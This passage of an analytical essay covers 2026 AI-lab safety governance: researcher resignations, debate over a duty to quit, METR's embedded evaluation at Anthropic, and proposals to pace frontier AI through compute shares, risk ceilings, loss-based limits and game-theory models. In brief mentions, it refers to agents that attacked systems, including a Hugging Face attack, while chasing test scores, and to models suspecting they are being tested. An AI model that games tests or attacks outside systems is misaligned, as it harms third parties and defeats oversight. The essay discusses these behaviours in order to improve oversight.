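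Joe Benton, who worked under Hubinger at Anthropic, also left, and moved to METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), published on September 11, he writes that he had left two weeks earlier, so Coxon's announcement can't have caused his departure, though it made him want to explain it sooner. He says that many of his former colleagues are terrified by the systems they are building but feel trapped in a race, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, even though continuing risks taking part in enormous harm.

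Benton thinks that even holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win, but that politicians won't agree to this while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them. A company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He therefore joined METR to help show that independent checks are possible. What he learned inside a lab should make him better at assessing one. But Anthropic loses an experienced safety researcher, and companies still largely decide what METR can see.

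The effect on the wider debate is harder to judge. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes public attention to AI risk surging after Coxon's announcement and growing further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. But The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), published within a day of the announcement, already mentions industry leaders urging a coordinated slowdown and recent bills to suspend AI progress until federal oversight is in place. Lawmakers must have drafted those bills before Coxon resigned. News of Senator Hawley's investigation of OpenAI came two days after the resignation, but the investigation concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei had his own reasons to call for a slower pace, including how fast AI was improving. Coxon may have affected the timing or tone of some of these statements, but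 we can't tell how much from the order of events.

A rough comparison is the earlier resignation of Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research and quit in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was in peril. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) describes widespread debate in the tech community, but the debate did not turn into comparable public alarm. Sharma had the more senior safety role, so rank doesn't explain the difference. His letter was less specific, since it mentioned a series of connected crises as well as AI. The timing was also different. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thinks the Hugging Face attack and AI's advances in mathematics had made people more receptive to warnings by September, so that an ordinary resignation could cause widespread alarm.

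If Lambert is right, another resignation or incident might have set off much the same reaction a few weeks later. Coxon, like the inventors of RLHF, would then deserve credit mainly for the time gained. And the hundredth researcher to quit over extinction risk will get less attention than Coxon did, but will leave the same gap at their lab.

The episode weakens two of Rogero's doubts. Coxon was junior and revealed no secret evidence, yet millions of people listened. But he was giving a general warning rather than exposing wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared what the pressure to race would lead it to do later. Someone trying to prove that a lab was hiding a dangerous model would still need access and evidence.

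### Is there a duty to quit?

Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* rejects the rule that worried employees must quit whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if their company is better than its competitors. Alexander defends burning the lead as a fallback if there is no global pause, and he thinks this fallback needs worried employees at the leading labs.

Mowshowitz summarises Alexander as arguing that a duty to quit makes sense only if one holds some combination of four beliefs: that alignment is nearly hopeless without a pause, that racing is wrong in itself, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help to bring about a pause. Alexander thinks telling everyone to stop unilaterally would hurt even the chances of a pause. Mowshowitz is unsure about the first belief, broadly accepts the others, and adds that the duty might hold for other reasons even if all four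 were false. He agrees that if every worried person left, it would damage the fallback plan for a world without a pause. He suspects a moderate number of resignations would help both the pause and the fallback, but he calls the overall effect unclear.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of survival with a global pause, and a 50% chance without one if worried researchers stay at the labs. If they leave, the 50% falls to 45%. If the chance of a pause is 20% when they stay, humanity's overall chance of survival is 58%. Leaving does better only if it raises the chance of a pause above about 29%. But if alignment without a pause is close to hopeless, with a survival chance of 10% if they stay and 9% if they leave, then leaving does better once it raises the chance of a pause above about 21%. Two people who want the same outcome can therefore give opposite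 advice, because one expects more from alignment research or less from politics.

Mowshowitz also believes that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. September provides much stronger evidence that resignations get attention than that they lead to a pause. As a middle course, a worried employee could stay and push for the kind of trial pause that Irving suggests, though this would probably get less public attention.

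The ethical disagreement is about who has to justify their choice. Mowshowitz thinks people helping to build something that might kill everyone should obviously stop, and that anyone who continues needs a very good reason. He usually judges acts by their consequences, but he thinks building such a thing looks wrong in itself. Alexander asks what would happen after they stopped, and sees no virtue in stopping if it leaves the future to less careful people.

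In a later reply, which Pace quotes, Alexander compares the safer labs to Ukraine. He thinks war is evil, but he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, because that would only help the other side. Pace instead compares the labs to a militia in Mexico. Drug cartels plan to overthrow the government, and the militia plans to do it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. A government that had stopped the cartels would arrest the militia's members too, rather than reward them.

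The comparisons make different assumptions about whether governments can stop every lab. Ukraine can't call on a higher power to disarm both armies, while Pace's government can arrest both groups. Joining a lab looks like joining the militia if governments can stop them all, and more like defending a country if they can't. But Ukrainian soldiers don't endanger all of humanity just by building up their army, whereas even a careful lab could build the system that kills everyone. Vitalik Buterin's moral test is whether the world would be better if everyone behaved the same way. That test counts against any lab that races because it trusts itself more than its competitors.

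None of these comparisons fits a safety researcher very well, since soldiers and militia members do the fighting. A researcher who builds monitors or looks for hidden aims is more like a medic, who can save lives but also help an army keep fighting. The rule that Alexander rejects has no exception for such people, but Carlsmith makes one. He names Hubinger, whose work at Anthropic he thinks is useful and morally right, even if the company turned out to do more harm than good overall.

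## Could outside checks, laws or a slower pace make it more reliable?

Outside checks, laws and a slower pace would each help with a different weakness of lab safety research. An outside assessor can notice that a lab is mistaken about a model, or that it has told the public less than it knows. A law can require a precaution that a company would otherwise drop under pressure from competitors. A slower pace gives researchers more time to study each generation of models before the next arrives. None of these measures is a method for aligning a superintelligence, though a law could stop companies from building one until they know how to align it.

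All three were under way or under discussion by the end of 2026, but nearly everything still depended on what companies would agree to.

### Audits and embedded evaluators

An auditor usually checks a particular claim, for instance by judging whether the evidence in a lab's report on a model supports its conclusion. An embedded evaluator stays at the lab and can look for problems that nobody asked about. In his September essay, Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models.

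How much access evaluators need depends on the claim they are checking. Suppose a lab says that its new coding model almost never hides faulty work. An outsider with a customer's account can give the model some tasks and count how often it does. But the lab may have trained the model on very similar tasks, and an evaluator would need the training records to find that out. Engineers may also have seen the model hide faulty work during their daily use of it and done nothing, which an evaluator could learn only from internal messages or from staff who feel free to talk. And if the lab is running an undisclosed model that behaves worse, the evaluator would need records of what the company's chips are doing to detect it.

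Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR see some of their private information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says this gave it more direct access and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had previously had. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators need enough expertise to know how tests go wrong, and shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

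Two press reports give different impressions of METR's independence, but both are right. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company can't veto the team's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stresses that Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. METR can therefore publish its conclusions, but possibly without some of the evidence for them.

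### What METR learned at Anthropic

The public soon learned something new through this arrangement. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report, which put the central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

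The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader would have imagined a wider margin. The margin matters because Anthropic promises in its policy to make delays, in some circumstances, once its models can compress two years of AI progress into one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

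Outside reviewers can also change what a company publishes. After reviewing Anthropic's February report on the same subject, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version.

Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking METR's reasoning, although METR published a table of the important evidence showing what it could and couldn't discuss. Even with the full evidence, METR's staff and Anthropic's own researchers remained very unsure how to interpret it.

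Better access doesn't improve the tests themselves. An evaluator checking Mythos 5.2 for hidden aims must use much the same methods as Anthropic's staff, and the model will be just as likely to suspect a test. So embedded evaluators can check a company's honesty much more easily than a model's.

### Who pays the evaluators?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that those supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that banks fear large fines. An evaluator invited by a company does not have the government's power behind them.

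Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators, and how much. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. He thinks the result would look less like bank supervision than like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

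Funding for outside checks is already hard to keep separate from the labs. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* says it took nothing from the companies themselves, had done no paid evaluations, and refuses money that would give a donor control over its findings. These rules prevent a donor from editing a report, but an organisation that relies on lab employees for 38% of its income still has a reason not to upset them.

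METR's November reviews are some evidence against Karpf, because in them METR disagreed with Anthropic on a point that matters to the company. But the reviews came only weeks after the team moved in, and the pressures Karpf describes would take longer to have an effect. A government could reduce those pressures by choosing the evaluators itself and charging the labs for them. Labs then couldn't replace a strict evaluator with an easier one or end the arrangement after a bad report.

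### The call for a slower pace

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow frontier AI deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They didn't ask any company to slow down yet, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option later.

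Amodei went further in September. His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Companies would keep training models, but would take enough time to align them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In his November essay, Amodei turned this into five principles for legislation:

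1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. Companies must test their models and undergo audits.
3. Frontier labs must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law must provide for pacing the frontier more generally.

He also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every AI regulation. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with this.

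Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Amodei runs the company that is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares. He thinks the plan would mostly require other companies to do what Anthropic already does, and he expects Anthropic to revise any proposal that gets in its way. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause gives some support to that prediction. A binding speed limit would be different, because it would restrict the leading company at least as much as its competitors and Anthropic couldn't cancel it.

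### Minimum shares of computing power

Anyone who wants to slow AI has to decide what to limit. The AI Futures Project, whose members include Eli Lifland, spent about a week on this question after the July statement. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the group describes four options for the US government, which it calls tentative.

| Rule | Example | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
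| Minimum shares | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when models are less dangerous |
| Only older models may help with AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Assessors can't prove their estimates |

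The minimum shares would leave only 5% of a lab's computing power for capability research. A quarter of all computing power would be far more than labs use for safety now. Anthropic estimated that safety took up 6% of its research computing in one week in July, and research computing is only part of its total.

An auditor could check the customers' share fairly easily by seeing whether chips are training a model or answering customers. It is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and much work is both. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results of everything they do with the safety share, along with nearly all the code. A company that secretly used those chips for capability research would pay for all of it and share the results with every competitor. Auditors would then only need to check that the company had published the work.

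Publication also has drawbacks. Researchers would avoid using the company's production code in experiments, because it would leak, which could make their safety work less relevant. Any capability gains that the work still produced would also reach every competitor, including foreign ones. The project therefore suggests starting at 5%, a share small enough that it wouldn't matter much if companies wasted it all on capabilities, and raising it to 25% if the results look good.

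A risk ceiling aims more directly at the goal. A lab could meet it by choosing a safer but less efficient design, and could move faster when it had strong evidence of safety. But the ceiling would have to be very high. The project's example is a US effort that cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while staying ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. For comparison, American aviation rules allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

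Assessors would also need to put numbers on a danger that nobody knows how to measure, and METR's early 2026 report offered no such numbers. Companies would press assessors for low figures, while a government could press for high ones to punish a company it disliked. Shares of computing power leave less room for both kinds of pressure.

### What about China?

Chinese labs could catch up if only American labs slowed down. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to close it if the US stopped. Chinese labs get much of their progress from copying American models and methods, so they would slow down too. By this estimate, an American law could gain about a year. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and that gaining that much time would require an international agreement.

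Slowing down could even protect the lead over China, if companies used the time to improve their security. A lab that races ahead with poor security may build a superhuman system and soon lose it to Chinese spies. Amodei wants to combine talks with restrictions on chip exports, and he welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the US and China agreed to set up in September. The hotline doesn't limit the pace of AI development, but two governments that report incidents to each other may find it easier to verify a limit later.

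### Pretraining loss as a shared measure

Companies that agree on a limit need to know who has reached it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss to judge this and published OpenAI's own figures.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.51. Perplexity is e^loss, which is 2.0 for the first model and 1.7 for the second.

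Pachocki suggested that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. There was already a warning in OpenAI's data on 13 models, which were tested on code from the company's own software that they hadn't seen in training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity, a measure of loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement itself causes this pattern. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this explanation but notes that OpenAI admits its test set was small.

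The main weakness is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly identical losses, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. These figures come from Anthropic's reply of December 4, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), as relayed by the Japanese site oaoage. Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve in the reply. He wants to share measurements but warns that a lab could shift its loss by changing the training mix or the format of the test. Each lab also uses its own code for the test, so outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves.

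A limit on loss alone might even add danger by making models harder to trust. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights Kaplan's concern that labs would get more out of reinforcement learning instead, which has alignment problems of its own. The summer's attacks came from agents trying to score well on tests, the kind of behaviour that badly designed reinforcement learning encourages.

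### When would two racing companies hold back?

Even a good shared measure doesn't give a company a reason to obey a limit. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each company in their model can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. Once that company passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk stays the same or grows as the company moves further above it. A disaster ends both companies' profits for good. Until then, each company earns more as its own capability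 rises and less as its rival's does.

Suppose the threshold rises by 0.6 units a year. Both companies' profits grow by 20% a year if they both race and by 12% if they both keep pace with safety. If exceeding the threshold carries a constant disaster risk of more than about 8% a year, both would be better off keeping pace with safety forever than racing forever.

Each company decides for itself, however, so there are three possible situations:

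- If the risk is low, both race, and no promise of joint restraint will hold.
- If the risk is moderate, racing and restraint can each sustain themselves. A company that expects its rival to race gains little by stopping, because the rival will bring the danger anyway. If it expects its rival to wait, racing ahead would create a danger that wasn't there.
- If the risk is high, restraint can last but permanent racing can't. A company in the lead would rather stop and let safety catch up, even if its rival catches up as well.

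In the middle case, a public promise can matter even if no one enforces it, because it changes what the other company expects. That is a reason to take the labs' statements and published losses seriously, if their competitors believe them.

Secrecy makes restraint harder, because the longer a company can hide its progress, the more it gains by racing. In this example, a company that races while its rival develops no faster than its safety research gains 0.4 units on that rival each year. The rival is 0.1 units behind if it notices after three months and 0.4 behind if it notices after a year. Embedded evaluators could reduce this problem if they can tell other labs or a government what a company has built but not released.

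The model also implies that different kinds of safety research could have opposite effects. Research that makes the threshold rise faster favours restraint, but research that only makes it less deadly to exceed the threshold favours racing, much as safer cars can encourage faster driving. However fast safety advances, racing can remain a stable outcome if both companies expect it.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do, but labs can spend more on it, and Pachocki thinks much of its progress depends on new AI models. They also assume that companies know how large the risk is. Real executives disagree about it, and one who believes the risk is low will race even if it is high. However, real companies may be more willing to hold back than those in the model, which care about a disaster only for the profits they would lose. Nobody has measured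 the real risk, so we can't tell which of the three situations the labs are in.

### Where should the extra computing power come from?

If a regulator wants more safety research, somebody has to give up chips for it. Gan asks whether they should come from customers or from capability research, using the AI Futures Project's example of a full-speed race that lasts 18 months. It begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The model works like this:

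1. A lab's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, half goes to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety.
2. Capability research speeds up with the square root of its computing power. Halving its share slows it to about 71% of its former pace. Stronger models also do research faster.
3. Danger comes from every month spent with a powerful model and from every step to a stronger one.
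4. Safety research builds up knowledge, which reduces all later danger.
5. A regulator chooses the shares that make catastrophe least likely, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months, and no advance in capability may come more than 12 months late.

A lab that moves chips from capability research to safety research delays its new models. This gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also exposes people to each dangerous model for longer and makes customers wait longer for better models. If the lab instead uses chips that were serving customers, new models arrive on the same schedule.

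In Gan's model, when customers pay for extra safety research and the lab does much of it early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the full-speed risk is lower. Early work helps more because a discovery in the first month protects from then on. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

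In both results, the extra safety research cuts the total danger over the period roughly in half. If *H* is that total, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A fall from 75% to 51% means *H* drops from about 1.39 to 0.71, and a fall from 25% to 14% means it drops from 0.29 to 0.15. The halving depends on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be, and the starting risks are also judgements rather than estimates from data. The model therefore can't establish that shifting chips to safety would prevent catastrophe a quarter of the time.

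The advice to take computing power from customers is also fragile. Taking it from them does less harm than taking it from capability research only if customers would receive more than 63.5% of the computing power once the race is over. They would get 95% if all the chips freed from capability research could serve them. If none could, they would stay at 45%, and some chips should come from capability research too. Gan also looked at one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. With so much going to research, slowing capability research does less harm whatever happens after the race. Slowing it also does less harm if the regulator will let customers lose about a third of their service, because each further chip taken from them does more damage.

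A regulator may have to fix the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan finds that this does little harm unless the safety research also makes models more capable. With these capability spillovers, the same shares can bring dangerous models sooner and change how much service customers lose, so a rule that seemed acceptable may not be.

The AI Futures Project assumes that its minimum share of 25% for published safety research would speed up capabilities as much as another 5% for capability research. By Gan's square-root rule, cutting the capability share from 50% to 5% would slow progress to 32% of its former pace without this spillover. With it, the capability share would effectively be 10% and the pace 45%. The same advance would then take 2.2 times as long as before, instead of 3.2 times. The minimum shares would still slow the lab a lot, but the spillover would remove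 nearly half of the added time.

### Antitrust law and legislation

Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking antitrust law, even if they want to prevent a disaster. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Legal doubts could discourage the kind of joint promise that Fudenberg and Koh's model supports. A lab takes less legal risk if it publishes its losses or adopts a limit on its own, which may be one attraction of Pachocki's proposal. A law that set the same limit for everyone would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with each other.

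Amodei presents his five principles only as an early outline of such a law, so they bind nobody unless lawmakers adopt them. People disagree about whether a federal law should stop states from making their own rules. Amodei publicly fought a 2025 attempt to block state rules without putting a federal law in their place. Mowshowitz would let a federal law override state rules only on the specific things it covers. He also reports that Amodei supports three bills (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), but these are meant to restrain China rather than American labs.

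The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order American labs to slow down today with almost no preparation. Some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, as might a new agency with the power to compel audits. The Trump administration has already held models back. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended for several weeks, and Nolan reports that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. But the administration acted with few rules and little transparency, so a lab could hardly plan its safety work around such decisions. Release controls alone also wouldn't have covered the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face, because the company never planned to release it.

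Karpf would rather see regulators use the powers they already have. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could be much more aggressive in enforcing rules and holding AI companies liable for harm their products cause. That could make companies more careful about ordinary accidents. But penalties come after the harm, so they are a weak defence against a catastrophe people can't recover from.
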